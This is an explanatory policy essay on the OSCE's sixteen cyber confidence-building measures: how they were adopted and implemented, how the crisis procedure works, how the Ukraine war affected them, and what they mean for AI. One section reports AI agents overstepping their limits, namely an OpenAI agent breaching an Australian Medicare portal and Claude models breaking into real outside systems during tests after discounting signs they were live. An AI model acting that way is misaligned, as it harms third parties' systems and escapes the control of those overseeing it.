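# The OSCE's cyber confidence-building measures and their relevance to AI security

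## What confidence-building measures are and which sixteen the OSCE adopted

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating States across North America, Europe and Central Asia, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The states decide by consensus, and their representatives meet weekly in Vienna as the Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular decision-making body. In 2013 and 2016 the Council adopted sixteen voluntary measures to keep incidents in computer networks from growing into political or military conflict. OSCE documents use the term "information and communication technologies" (ICT) for what most people call cyber. The OSCE has since begun discussing AI, and the sixteen measures are one possible model for rival states that want to lower similar risks around AI.

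A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed step, such as sharing information or naming a contact, that lowers the risk of states misreading each other. CBMs are meant to prevent conflicts that nobody wants. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, stressed the word "accidental" when he described the idea at *Building Cyber Confidence Between Adversaries* (2017), a briefing by the Helsinki Commission, the US government agency that monitors OSCE commitments. Pleil (2025) similarly writes in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* that CBMs cannot prevent intentional wars, but can slow escalation that neither side intended.

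Cyber incidents can easily lead to such spirals. At the same briefing, Jaisha Wray, a State Department official who had sat in many of the OSCE meetings, gave three reasons. A state sees no outward signs that an incident is coming. If it finds a foreign intruder in its systems, it may not know what the intruder wants. And everyone is vulnerable because everyone depends on the same technologies. Pleil adds that states sometimes set up access to a rival's systems long before any conflict, and that the victim can hardly tell this from ordinary espionage.

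Suppose a country's power grid fails and its government suspects a neighbour. A confidence-building measure (CBM) gives that government a contact to call in the neighbouring capital, and perhaps some earlier knowledge of how the neighbour organises its cyber forces. Other approaches are more ambitious. A treaty would give the government a legal claim if the neighbour had broken a promise, an arms limit would have capped the tools the neighbour could hold, and a norm sets a shared standard of conduct, such as that no state should attack another's critical infrastructure. *Promoting Cyber Stability between States* (Radicevic, 2018) treats CBMs as the practical way to apply norms, since agreement on a norm does not guarantee that anyone follows it.

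These categories sometimes overlap. The Treaty on Open Skies, which lets states fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, is legally binding and also builds confidence. The OSCE's cyber measures, however, are voluntary. They are "politically binding", meaning that governments have publicly committed to them without taking on a legal obligation. The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* describes them as non-binding and adds that all 57 states made a political commitment to follow them. As Pleil explains, states often honour such commitments because breaking them damages their reputation and strains their relations with others.

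### Cold War precedents and types of measure

Neukirch (2012), in *Confidence building in the OSCE*, traces the term "confidence-building measures" (CBMs) to Cold War steps to reduce the fear of attack between East and West. The best-known early example is the 1963 hotline between the leaders in Moscow and Washington, set up to keep an accident or miscalculation from starting a nuclear war. Maurer, citing the strategist Thomas Schelling, notes that the first such measures came more from military commanders than from diplomats. In 1975 thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which first formally stated the purpose of CBMs as reducing the danger of armed conflict through misunderstanding, especially where states lack clear and timely information about military activities. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verification. States had to announce large exercises in advance and, up to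 a yearly quota, had no right to refuse on-site inspections demanded by other states. The Vienna Document of 17 November 1990 extended the Stockholm measures, according to the later edition reprinted by the Hamburg peace-research institute IFSH (1997). Radicevic describes the cyber measures as modelled on the Vienna Document, without its military content.

Wray sorted cyber CBMs into three types. Transparency measures reduce uncertainty about what a state intends, for example by publishing its strategy. Cooperation measures give states channels for handling an incident together. Constraint measures, which Wray called "stability measures" and described as self-restraint, limit what states may do. Wray told the briefing that the OSCE set had no constraint measures. Pleil, using an older scheme from the Cold War literature, notes that measures limiting military activity have been the hardest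 to negotiate.

The OSCE adopted eleven of its sixteen measures in 2013 and five in 2016. It classes the first group as transparency measures and the second as cooperation measures, but the types don't divide exactly by year. Wray's own example of a cooperation measure was CBM 3, on consultations, which dates from 2013, and CBM 16, from 2016, is largely about sharing information.

### How the states adopted the measures

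According to Hitchens and Gallagher's *Building Confidence in the Cybersphere* (2018), the OSCE's work on the subject began in 2011 with plans for a conference on what role the organisation might play. On 26 April 2012 the Permanent Council adopted Decision 1039, which created an Informal Working Group (IWG) of national experts under the OSCE's Security Committee. The country chairing the OSCE appoints the group's chair each year. The group's mandate, given in full in the German text of the decision, *Entwicklung vertrauensbildender Maßnahmen zur Verminderung der Konfliktrisiken* (OSCE, 2012), was to draft a set of CBMs, help the states reach consensus on adopting them within 2012, and report on progress, with preliminary proposals due by 31 July.

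The Permanent Council adopted the first eleven measures on 3 December 2013, in Decision 1106, eleven months after the target date. The OSCE (2013) titled them an "initial set", so the states evidently expected more to follow. The states also extended the working group. Under CBM 11, its experts meet at least three times a year to discuss the information that states have exchanged and to explore further measures.

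Russia joined the consensus in 2013 but attached an interpretative statement, which records how a state reads a text it has accepted. The OSCE's *Journal of the 975th Special Plenary Meeting of the Permanent Council* lists the statement beside the decision. Russia's contribution to the next round was milder and was headed simply "Statement".

That round ended on 10 March 2016, when the Permanent Council adopted Decision 1202, which added five measures and combined them with the first eleven in one text. Germany held the OSCE's chair and the United States chaired the working group. The OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016) reproduces statements by Russia, the European Union and the United States, which all welcomed the result but interpreted it differently.

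The Russian delegation emphasised three features: the measures are voluntary, states have the key role in protecting critical infrastructure, and information is shared through authorised and protected channels. Five days later, the Russian Foreign Ministry presented the same three points as the main elements of Russia's approach in its *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2016). The US delegation instead described the Internet as a tool for human rights and spoke of governing it together with companies, civil society and engineers. The EU also wanted to involve the private sector and civil society, and it said that carrying out the 2013 measures should remain a priority. Ukraine and Georgia aligned themselves with the EU statement.

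The text includes language that suited both camps. For Moscow, all five new measures include the words "on a voluntary basis", and CBM 15 refers to "legally-authorized authorities". For the other camp, CBM 12 encourages states to invite companies, academics and civil society to their workshops, and CBM 14 promotes partnerships between governments and business.

Russia drew a broader conclusion, that "regardless of the political situation, consensus can be reached" on fundamental questions of information security. The day's agenda gives this some support. At the same meeting, Ukraine, the EU and the United States spoke about Russia's "ongoing aggression against Ukraine", two years after Russia seized Crimea. The states could therefore agree on cyber CBMs during a bitter dispute, although the measures required little of each state.

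In December 2016 the OSCE's foreign ministers endorsed Decision 1202 in Hamburg. Their Decision 5/16 (OSCE, 2016) put new weight on carrying out the existing measures, including keeping contact points up to date and working out procedures for consultations. The ministers still foresaw additional CBMs and invited concrete proposals by 30 June 2017.

In practice, the OSCE spent 2017 on implementation. The working group concentrated on combining CBMs 3, 8 and 13 into a procedure for consultation in a crisis. According to Radicevic, CBM 3 provides for the consultations, CBM 8 for the people who hold them and CBM 13 for the secure channel they use. In July the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE's body for military matters, adopted a decision, listed by the OSCE as 5/17, on using the OSCE Communications Network to support the cyber measures. On 8 December the foreign ministers adopted a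 separate decision with the same number. According to the OSCE's summary, they tasked the organisation with finding ways to strengthen its work as a practical platform for reducing the risk of conflict, and invited its partner countries outside the region to join the dialogue. The list of measures has stayed at sixteen.

### The sixteen measures

Five of the measures in Decision 1202 concern what states tell one another:

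- CBM 1: states give their national views on ICT threats, in as much detail as they choose.
- CBM 4: states share what they have done to keep the Internet open, interoperable, secure and reliable.
- CBM 7: states share how they organise their cyber security, with their strategies, policies and programmes, again to the extent they choose.
- CBM 9: states provide lists of their national terms with definitions, and in the longer term try to write a common glossary.
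- CBM 16: states encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities and share information on remedies.

Another five concern contact and consultation:

- CBM 3: states hold consultations to reduce the risk of misperception and of political or military tension, and to protect critical infrastructure.
- CBM 8: states name a contact point, update the details every year and report any change within thirty days.
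- CBM 10: states exchange views over OSCE platforms, including its Communications Network.
- CBM 11: national experts meet at least three times a year.
- CBM 13: states run activities for officials and experts in support of protected communication channels, and clarify how to handle requests about ICT incidents.

The other six concern working together more broadly:

- CBM 2: states help their competent national bodies to cooperate and exchange information.
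- CBM 5: states use the OSCE as a platform for dialogue, good practice and information on capacity-building.
- CBM 6: states should have modern laws that let their authorities cooperate quickly against terrorist or criminal use of ICT.
- CBM 12: states hold workshops, seminars and roundtables on ways to prevent conflict.
- CBM 14: states promote public-private partnerships and exchange good practice in responding to common threats.
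- CBM 15: states encourage regional cooperation between the authorities that protect critical infrastructure.

CBM 15 is the most detailed. It suggests forms of cooperation such as crisis procedures for cross-border disruptions, national scales for rating how serious an incident is, and an exchange of views on which infrastructure counts as critical.

The "Practical Considerations" section explains how states exchange information. Each state compiles its answers into one submission, in English or with an English translation, and the OSCE circulates it to the other participating States. The first exchange was due by 31 October 2014, with another due every year after that. A state that wants to know more about another's submission may ask in the working group or approach that state directly, but the text doesn't require the other state to answer.

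The states bargained over the wording of the measures. Most of the measures qualify the main verb with "voluntarily" or "on a voluntary basis", and CBM 6 only encourages states to act. The exceptions are CBM 5, on using the OSCE as a platform; CBM 11, on the three meetings held each year; and the core of CBM 8, under which states "will nominate a contact point". Hitchens and Gallagher compare this phrase with a report that a UN group of government experts issued the same year, which recommended only that states "should consider exchanging information" on their contact points. They conclude that the OSCE's language is more directive, though its agreements are just as voluntary.

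The phrase "will nominate" in CBM 8 creates no legal duty, but it does create a commitment that others can check by seeing whether a state has a name on the list. Pleil finds that measures with a concrete output of this kind are the easiest to monitor. The firm wording covers only naming a contact and keeping the details current. The measure uses the word "voluntary" for providing contact details of the national bodies that manage incidents, and for the arrangements that would let a state raise a concern rapidly at the level of national security. A government can therefore meet the firm part of CBM 8 by naming an official who has no quick way to reach anyone with the power to decide.

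Other measures are worded even more loosely. Under CBM 13, states promise only activities "to support the facilitation" of protected channels, so a seminar would be enough. Under CBM 15, they will "encourage, facilitate and/or participate in" cooperation, so encouragement alone is enough. Pleil's account of how states draft cyber CBMs explains much of this loose wording, since negotiators looked for language that everyone could accept and left the details of implementation for later.

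### What the texts leave out

None of the sixteen measures gives states a way to verify that other governments do what they have said. Hitchens and Gallagher connect this with CBMs being voluntary and usually lacking agreed ways to verify compliance or settle disputes. Voluntariness cannot fully explain the gap, because the Stockholm Document was also only politically binding and it had compulsory inspections.

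The difficulty of verifying cyber capabilities explains more. Inspectors can count tanks, but malware can be copied in seconds, and states have no agreed definition of a cyberweapon. Some intruders use no malware, only the administrative tools already on the target's machines. Budgets also reveal little, since defenders use much the same software as attackers. An inspection would require access to national systems, which could expose the weaknesses a state wants to hide. Pleil, who describes these difficulties, does not think they rule out verification, because states already admit international inspectors to secure nuclear sites, and spending on specialist staff might reveal something about a state's cyber programme. Pleil thinks the gap probably reflects a lack of political will as well as a lack of methods. As a result, restraint would be hard to detect even if it occurred. When the moderator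 of the 2017 briefing asked whether Russia would honour these measures any better than its arms control commitments, Alex Crowther of the US National Defense University replied that if the Russians were keeping to them, "we might not know it".

The texts also put no limit on cyber operations. The word "attack" appears in none of the sixteen measures. A state may share its strategy under CBM 7 and go on building the forces that the strategy describes. CBM 16 encourages people to report vulnerabilities, but nothing in it calls for intelligence services to give up the ones they keep for their own use. This omission matters because, as Hitchens and Gallagher recall, the WannaCrypt ransomware of 2017, which hit hospitals among thousands of other targets, drew on tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The UN expert reports do set limits on state conduct, but only as voluntary norms.

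The measures also include no procedure for attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack. The US delegation spoke in 2016 of "virtually untraceable" attacks. Under CBM 3 a state that suspects another can ask for consultations, and under CBM 8 it knows whom to ask. But the measures don't provide for a joint investigation, a standard of evidence or a neutral body to weigh the claims, and the suspected state may decline to talk. Radicevic warns that even accurate attribution may not show a clear link between the attacker and a government.

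Finally, the decisions set no penalty for ignoring a measure. A state that breaks these political commitments risks only its reputation, and only if others notice. Others will notice an empty line in the list of contacts, but they are much less likely to notice a thin submission under CBM 7 or a consultation that never took place. Such failures are even harder to notice because the OSCE does most of this work in closed sessions, as Hitchens and Gallagher observe.

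## How states have carried out and used the measures

All 57 states agreed to the sixteen measures, but they have been uneven in implementing them, which means doing the work each measure calls for, such as naming a contact. Only a handful have reported using a measure in a real incident, for example by having an official call the contact in another capital about an attack. The people who run the system worry about this gap. In May 2026 Szilvia Tóth, the cyber security officer at the OSCE Secretariat, joined interface's *Panel Discussion* in Berlin, where one of the guiding questions was what incentives would get states to use the measures as well as implement them.

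In its review of the first ten years, the OSCE reports that implementation rose from 61% of states in 2015 to 98% in 2022. A state counts towards this figure if it implements just one of the sixteen measures, so the figure is not much help in judging how fully states have carried them out. The 2022 figure represents 56 of 57 states, the same number that had named a contact under CBM 8. Pleil thinks CBM 8 probably accounts for the result, in which case the figure shows little beyond how many states have named a contact.

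### How far states have implemented the measures

The main evidence is the study that Pleil wrote for interface, a European technology-policy think tank, in December 2025. Pleil worked from documents and expert interviews, looked for things that states had observably done, and placed each measure in one of four grades. No OSCE measure received the lowest grade, "not implemented". The other three came out as follows:

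- Widely implemented (eleven): CBM 3 on consultations, 5 on the OSCE as a platform, 6 on legislation, 7 on national strategies, 8 on contact points, 9 on terminology, 10 on OSCE communication channels, 11 on expert meetings, 13 on protected channels, 14 on public-private partnerships and 15 on critical infrastructure.
- Implemented, but not widely (four): CBM 1 on views of threats, 4 on an open Internet, 12 on workshops and 16 on software vulnerabilities.
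- Not enough data (one): CBM 2 on cooperation between national bodies.

Pleil gives a measure the top grade if a large majority of states either implement it or take part in activities aimed at implementing it. CBM 3 qualifies by the second route. No state had applied it in a real case when Pleil wrote, so its grade reflects readiness, based on a written procedure and two exercises.

Pleil's main evidence that states have carried out CBM 6, on cybercrime laws, is that 85% of OSCE states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. But that treaty came into force in 2004, nine years before the OSCE adopted CBM 6, and Pleil acknowledges that states did not make such laws in order to implement the measure. The OSCE's own contribution is smaller and easier to trace. In 2020 it began a project for five Central Asian states outside the Convention. By mid-2024, the project had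 trained nearly 600 police officers and prosecutors.

The grades for CBMs 14 and 15 are also based partly on policies that governments adopted for their own reasons. Pleil calls this "implicit" implementation and warns against counting every policy that fits a measure's aims. The grades don't separate these policies from those adopted because of the measures, so a reader who sees only "widely implemented" cannot tell how much the OSCE contributed.

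The grades are also hard to compare. CBM 10 gets the top grade because a growing number of states are connected to the OSCE Communications Network, but Pleil notes under CBM 1 that only some states use it regularly. CBM 5 gets the top grade largely for workshops and training, while CBM 12, which is about workshops, gets the lower one. CBM 7 keeps its high grade although states now use the online platform where they share their strategies somewhat less.

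Of the eleven grades, those for CBM 8 and CBM 11 are the most reliable because their results are easy to check. CBM 11 requires three working group meetings a year, and the group holds about four. For most of the other measures, Pleil's result is better read as showing that most states do something relevant.

### Adopters, a glossary and severity scales

The texts left open what each measure meant in practice, so in 2018 the chair of the working group launched the "Adopt-a-CBM" initiative, under which a state or group of states volunteers to champion one measure. Adopters write discussion papers, send questionnaires to other governments and organise events. The OSCE counted 23 adopters and nine adopted measures in 2023. By the end of 2025 Pleil could identify 26 adopters and eleven measures. Russia is not among the adopters that Pleil names, although some adopters have not made their role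 public. Much of their output is surveys and reports, but Germany and Switzerland, as adopters of CBM 3, also produced the procedure states use to request information and consultations.

CBM 9, on national terms and a common glossary, shows how much a willing adopter can do. Switzerland paid for a first study of definitions in 2014. Serbia then adopted the measure, and in 2020 a team of university students reviewed all 225 documents states had posted on the OSCE's platform. They found more than 1,800 terms, and the public website now lists over 2,000. Where a state had published an official English version of a law, the students copied the English definition. Otherwise they translated only the term, left its definition in the original language, and invited governments to supply the missing translation.

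States never went on to produce the common glossary, and according to Serbia's website, none is now planned. Pleil attributes this to the political and ideological differences built into the vocabulary. The OSCE's members could not even agree on a name for the field, so the organization writes "cyber/ICT security." The list of national terms is still useful because an official can check what another government means by a word before reacting to it. But states have given up on the glossary, which was the harder half of CBM 9, and Pleil's top grade for the measure covers only the list.

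A national severity scale ranks cyber incidents by size and effect, so that a foreign government can tell what a warning means. Without a scale, the wording can be unclear, because one government may call an incident "serious" when a ministry's website goes down while another may use the word only for a blackout. CBM 15 suggests such scales, and 35 of the 57 OSCE states have one or are developing one. France surveyed what states needed in 2020, and the OSCE published a report on existing practice in 2022 and a step-by-step handbook in 2025. OSCE staff also gave tailored help to Uzbekistan, Moldova and Ukraine.

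The OSCE is probably responsible for a minority of the 35. An EU directive has led almost all of the EU's 27 members to set up such systems, independently of CBM 15, and the United States and the United Kingdom have similar frameworks. The OSCE's influence is likely to be greatest in countries such as the three it helped directly.

### How the crisis procedure would work

Four of the measures fit together into a procedure for handling an incident. Suppose that malware stops the trains in Country A one night, and that A's technicians trace it to servers in Country B, a neighbour with which A is on bad terms. B's intelligence service may be responsible. So may criminals who rent the servers, or a third country that wants A to blame B. A could then proceed as follows:

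1. Under CBM 8, A looks up B's contacts in the OSCE directory. There is typically a technical contact in the national team that responds to computer emergencies and a policy contact in the foreign ministry.
2. Under CBM 10, A writes to B over the OSCE Communications Network, a secure system that links the capitals. Ordinary email would be a poor choice while an intruder may be reading it.
3. Under CBM 13, A fills in one of nine standard templates. They cover such purposes as reporting an incident, requesting information, expressing a concern and asking for consultations. A might begin by asking who controls the servers.
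4. Under CBM 3, if the reply doesn't settle the matter, A asks for consultations. There A can seek an explanation, ask B to stop the activity or ask for its help.

The templates matter because a tired official writing freely late at night could easily turn a question into an accusation. When a form is marked as a request for information, the receiving state knows to read it as one. The procedure is also discreet, so the requesting state doesn't have to publicly accuse the other or reveal how it traced the attack.

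If criminals were behind the attack, B has good reason to say so and to help. If B's own service did it, B can deny everything or fail to reply, and the procedure has no further step. The procedure can therefore correct A's suspicion if B was not responsible, but A cannot use it to confirm that B was.

Nadja Douglas, who leads a project on the OSCE at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), compares these measures with Cold War ones in SWP's podcast *Keeping the Lights On* (2026). She likens the contact network to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and CBM 3 to the Vienna Document's mechanism for clarifying unusual military activity. That older mechanism could not simply be extended to cyber incidents. Pleil notes that the OSCE's existing crisis procedures were written for conventional forces and fit poorly, so Germany and Switzerland had to write new ones.

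### Checks, exercises and real uses

About 60% of states had named a contact by 2015, and all but one now have. The OSCE Secretariat has run communications checks since 2016, now twice a year, to find out whether the contacts answer. In the simplest kind, contacts have 24 hours to confirm that their details are correct. In the harder kind, they have 48 hours to work through a fictional cross-border incident using the online platform and the templates.

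Pleil reports a good response rate overall, but the Secretariat gives states only anonymised results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the governments most likely to need each other in a crisis are among those that reply. The deadlines are also generous enough that a contact who answers after 23 hours passes the simple check. By then, a government facing a blackout may already have decided whom to blame.

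Tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a fictional crisis, are closer to how the measures would be used in a real one. In 2024 states tested the consultations of CBM 3 together with other measures, and Pleil describes the exercise as successful and the participants as constructively engaged. A follow-up exercise in 2025 added the contact points, the Communications Network and the templates. Such exercises can test whether officials understand the procedure, but not whether a government would trust it during a real attack, when the answers would come from the state it suspects.

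The Secretariat also holds a yearly meeting so that the contacts know one another. At the 2024 meeting, which 86 people from 51 states attended, Tóth described the network as "not simply a virtual phonebook" but a living community, according to the OSCE. The OSCE reports that 63 people from 41 states attended the June 2026 meeting, where they discussed how to make existing mechanisms better known. Two meetings are too few to establish a decline, but sixteen states sent nobody in 2026, and attendance may be a better sign of an active network than the number of listed contacts.

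The Secretariat doesn't track how often states use the directory. What outsiders know comes from governments that chose to talk about it, mostly at the United Nations. Pleil records three cases:

- Kazakhstan asked another state for information through the network during a cyber incident.
- Czechia used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn other OSCE states of malicious activity against hospitals.
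- Germany has used it since May 2022 to share information on major incidents, including the 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, a company that runs computer systems for local governments in North Rhine-Westphalia.

These cases show that states use the network for real communication. But Czechia and Germany were passing on warnings, which is useful between friendly states and requires little trust. Kazakhstan's request comes closest to the purpose of the measures because one government needed an answer from another, though the public account doesn't say which state it asked or what answer it received. In none of the three cases is a government known to have raised a suspicion with the state it suspected.

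### The effect of the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained parts of the OSCE, which depends on consensus and goodwill. States went five years without agreeing on a common budget until March 2026, according to SHR Monitor's *Postscript* (2026). SWP's Douglas sees no political will left to develop the cyber measures further and thinks states could not adopt even the existing sixteen today. States had already turned from drafting measures to implementing them in 2017, but the war has made it much harder to resume drafting.

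The working group continued its technical work. Its 2026 sessions included one on 2 June and one on 23 November, when Virtual Routes (2026), a cyber policy organisation, briefed it on AI. The June session took place during two days of events that also included officials from Australia, Japan, South Korea and Thailand, according to the OSCE (2026). Douglas calls the group one of the last places in the OSCE where Russia still takes part in discussion. Germany began using the contact network more actively three months after the invasion, and says it did so because of the heightened tensions.

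This part survived partly because the group counts as a technical body and keeps out political questions, above all who carried out which attack. Funding probably helped too. Voluntary contributions from individual governments pay for much of the cyber work, so it depended less on the blocked budget. Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, for example, funded the 2026 meeting of contact points. In *The OSCE as a yardstick for multilateral security*, Douglas describes the same split in the OSCE's military reporting, where implementation continues beneath a politicised official agenda.

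The multilateral format may have helped too. The United States and Russia once had bilateral cyber CBMs, including a direct voice line between senior officials, but Pleil writes that these lasted only until Russia's first invasion of Ukraine in 2014. It is harder for a state to leave a forum where 56 others remain than to close a bilateral channel, and it has less to gain by leaving.

The group survived by setting attribution aside, which means it can discuss severity scales with Russia but not what Russia is doing. By Douglas's rough figures, recorded cyber incidents in the OSCE region have grown from just over a hundred before 2022 to more than a thousand since 2025, with Russia among the main aggressors. Douglas fairly points out that the measures were never meant to reduce the number of attacks, but that also limits what they can do about a deliberate campaign. In December 2025, according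 to Alexandra Paulus, who heads SWP's research on cyber security, Russian actors came close to causing a large winter blackout in Poland. If the damage was intended, consultations under CBM 3 would have had little misunderstanding to clear up.

Douglas and Paulus draw different lessons from this. Douglas wants to keep the technical channels open and leave attribution out of them, and stresses their value to smaller states, which have few other places to discuss the subject. Paulus also wants to keep the forums, but would spend little on them while results are unlikely. He prefers smaller coalitions on single problems such as ransomware, along with sanctions on the states responsible for attacks. The SWP Comment of September 2026 is closer to the more hopeful view. Douglas, Hemmelskamp and Muschick (2026), in *Multilateral Cooperation and Confidence-Building in Cyberspace*, present the OSCE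 as a "laboratory for cooperative cybersecurity". The description fits because the OSCE can still try out procedures, though it can no longer agree on new commitments.

Switzerland, which chairs the OSCE in 2026, held a conference in Zug on cyber escalation on the day the Comment appeared. According to La Télé's *La Suisse promeut la cyberdiplomatie à Zoug sous l'égide de l'OSCE* (2026), the Swiss defence minister, Martin Pfister, told delegates that states must set up information channels before they need them, and that mediation must follow if diplomacy fails. The programme presented "cyber mediation" as a new tool of prevention. The plans also included an exercise in which state representatives would test preventive diplomacy in a massive cyber incident, according to Vindobona's *Swiss Diplomacy Faces Tough Test This Year* (2026). The OSCE (2026) concluded that preventing escalation requires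 stronger dialogue.

In the invented case above, the procedure ends when B denies everything. A mediator could at least carry messages between the two governments or suggest a way to examine the evidence, but both governments would have to accept the mediator, and B would have little reason to do so if it were guilty.

### Why nobody can show that the measures averted a conflict

No study shows that the OSCE's cyber measures have prevented a conflict. Such a study would be very hard to do, mainly because of secrecy. Paulus explains on SWP's podcast that military planners are unlikely to tell anyone what they would have done without a contact to call. The consultations are also confidential, and the Secretariat keeps no record of how states use the directory.

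Paulus has searched national cyber strategies, diplomatic statements and governments' public accusations of cyberattacks for indirect evidence that states use the measures. The measures play no role in any of them. Their absence from the accusations is weak evidence of disuse, because a successful private consultation would leave no public accusation. The strategies are stronger evidence, since a government that relied on the measures in a crisis would probably mention them when it set out its plans.

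Even with full access to the files, a researcher would struggle to isolate the measures' effect. All 57 states adopted them together, so the region has no comparable group without them, and a government worried about an attack can also use its embassies, allies or intelligence contacts. Escalation is also rare. Pleil lists several cyber operations that misled investigators or spread beyond their targets, and adds that none led to a wider conflict. Paulus cites research finding that cyber operations often ease tensions, as when the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet malware against Iran's nuclear programme instead of an air strike. If incidents seldom escalate whether or not governments contact each other, years without a cyber war are poor evidence that such contact prevents escalation.

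The strongest claim of a practical benefit concerns resilience. Douglas writes that Moldova and Armenia withstood campaigns of cyber attacks and disinformation around their elections partly because they had received training and other help, some of it through the OSCE. That is plausible, but Moldova also receives EU support as a candidate for membership, and Douglas doesn't try to separate the effects of the two. Showing that the measures had stopped an escalation would require records from both capitals of what leaders were about to do before a call between them, and why they changed their minds.

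## How AI has entered the OSCE's cyber work and proposals for new measures

States could apply the sixteen existing measures to cyber incidents that involve AI. They could also write new measures for AI itself, covering how armed forces use it or how companies test it, for example. Applying the existing measures requires no new agreement because they concern the use of ICT in general, which includes an AI system that gets into a network. New measures would need the consent of all 57 OSCE states, and Douglas, speaking on SWP's podcast, considered that impossible for now.

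### AI on the OSCE's agenda

Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, lists informal OSCE talks on military AI between 2014 and 2021, and formal ones from 2019 to 2021 in the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly and its Forum for Security Co-operation. These talks included debate on whether to update older arms control texts, among them the Vienna Document, to account for AI. Neither body has returned to the subject recently, though talks have continued in other formats, some with the OSCE's Asian partners.

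As chair, Finland held a cyber conference in Helsinki in autumn 2025, where participants discussed how to respond to the challenges AI poses (OSCE, 2025). Switzerland, the next chair, put more emphasis on technology. The Swiss Federal Council's *Programme of Switzerland's OSCE chairpersonship in 2026* (2025) made "anticipating technologies" one of five priorities. It also set out a plan for the September cyber conference in Zug, where states would examine the cyber measures, the role of consultations after major incidents, and what AI and the private sector might contribute. The plan treated AI as a possible help in a crisis but did not list it as a cause.

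The AI panel at the chair's Geneva conference in May 2026 had the same slant. It dealt with early warning and conflict analysis, and heard about an AI platform for planning and monitoring peace strategies, according to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship's *Anticipating Technologies* (2026). Onori, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's special representative on AI, held talks in Vienna that touched on AI's role in mediation and consultation mechanisms. In the Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence advances co-operation on AI governance*, Onori calls AI a "risk multiplier" in conflicts, but also a possible tool for building confidence.

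This work is mostly about using AI to prevent conflict. It is useful, but a program that forecasts unrest will not help a government find out why a foreign AI system is inside its network.

On 23 November 2026, James Shires, co-director of Virtual Routes, briefed the Informal Working Group in Vienna, which looks after the sixteen measures, on the intersection between AI and cybersecurity. A briefing by an outside expert does not commit states to anything. AI is also missing from the OSCE's account of the June meeting of contact points, the officials who would have to answer a call from another state. They discussed the new UN mechanism on cyber issues, the Communications Network and their national experiences.

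### An AI agent in another state's system

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction. An agent deployed by a company in Country B could enter a government system in Country A without anyone at the company intending it.

Companies disclosed similar incidents in 2026. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told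 they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the Internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

A targeted government would know none of this. It would see an intruder working from servers in Country B and might well suspect B's intelligence service.

If A notices the intrusion first, the crisis procedure applies as it stands, and A can ask B's contact for information or consultations. The procedure should work better here than in most cases, since B's government did nothing wrong and has good reason to help. But B's contact has nothing to tell A until the company explains what happened. No measure obliges a company to answer its own government, and CBM 14 only promotes partnerships with business. Unless B has made arrangements with the company beforehand,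 its contact has to find the right person there while A waits.

It is much less clear what should happen if the company notices first, because the measures operate between states and only a private firm knows what happened. The sixteen measures don't specify whether the company should warn its own government or the agency whose system the agent entered. They also don't specify whether a government that receives the warning has to pass it to A, or how soon. B may use the network to warn A, as Czechia and Germany have done with other incidents, but only if somebody has told B's contact.

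The United States and Australia are close allies with many ways of reaching each other, so what the Medicare case lacked was a duty to notify. The OSCE measures would not have supplied one, because CBM 8 asks only participating States to name a contact, and Australia is one of the OSCE's Asian partners. Partners can see some of the system at work. According to the OSCE, Australian representatives observed the working group's meeting on 2 June, the same month as the breach. Between allies, a delay of about three months causes embarrassment and a political row, but a rival that discovered the intrusion during those months would have had time to reach its own conclusions about who was behind it.

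Several other measures touch the case at the edges:

- CBM 6, on cybercrime laws, may not fit, since police may struggle to treat a break-in as a crime if no person intended it.
- Under CBM 7, states could say which national body deals with AI companies.
- CBM 9 would help if governments published their terms for an intrusion that nobody ordered.
- On the severity scales that CBM 15 suggests, an accident and an attack could receive the same grade if they did the same damage.
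- CBM 16 covers the software weakness through which an agent got in, but not the fact that it got in.

Such accidents also give a guilty government a new excuse. If B's intelligence service had used a commercial AI agent to enter A's system, B could blame the company and call the episode a failed test. A would want to see the company's records of the agent's instructions, but the company could refuse, citing trade secrets or customer privacy. The working group cannot help with this because it keeps attribution out of its discussions.

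States could narrow the notification gap without adopting a new measure. A government could require AI companies on its territory to report break-ins by their AI agents to its CBM 8 contact. The states that have volunteered to develop CBM 3 could draft a template for this purpose, in addition to the nine that exist. Governments may still hesitate to tell a rival that a domestic company has lost control of its product, and under the present texts they would be free not to.

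### The first proposals, in 2023 and 2024

Proposals for confidence-building on AI itself came largely from outside the OSCE. At a workshop hosted by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society drew up six measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, published the results. Each has a nearest relative among the OSCE measures, or none:

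- **Crisis hotlines** (CBM 8 and CBM 13). A call could clear up who, or what, was responsible for a military escalation. But a line is no use if nobody picks up. In February 2023 China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary about a Chinese balloon over the United States.
- **Incident sharing** (CBM 16, which covers software flaws but not incidents). Participants left open which model behaviours would count as an incident, why anyone would report one, and how to get accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.
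- **System cards** (CBM 7, distantly). In these documents a developer sets out a model's intended uses, its limits and its test results. Outsiders have trouble checking them, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what its model can do.
- **Content provenance and watermarks** (no OSCE relative). These methods show that AI produced a picture or a text. Ordinary image compression removes some watermarks, and some states prefer technologies that are hard to trace back to them.
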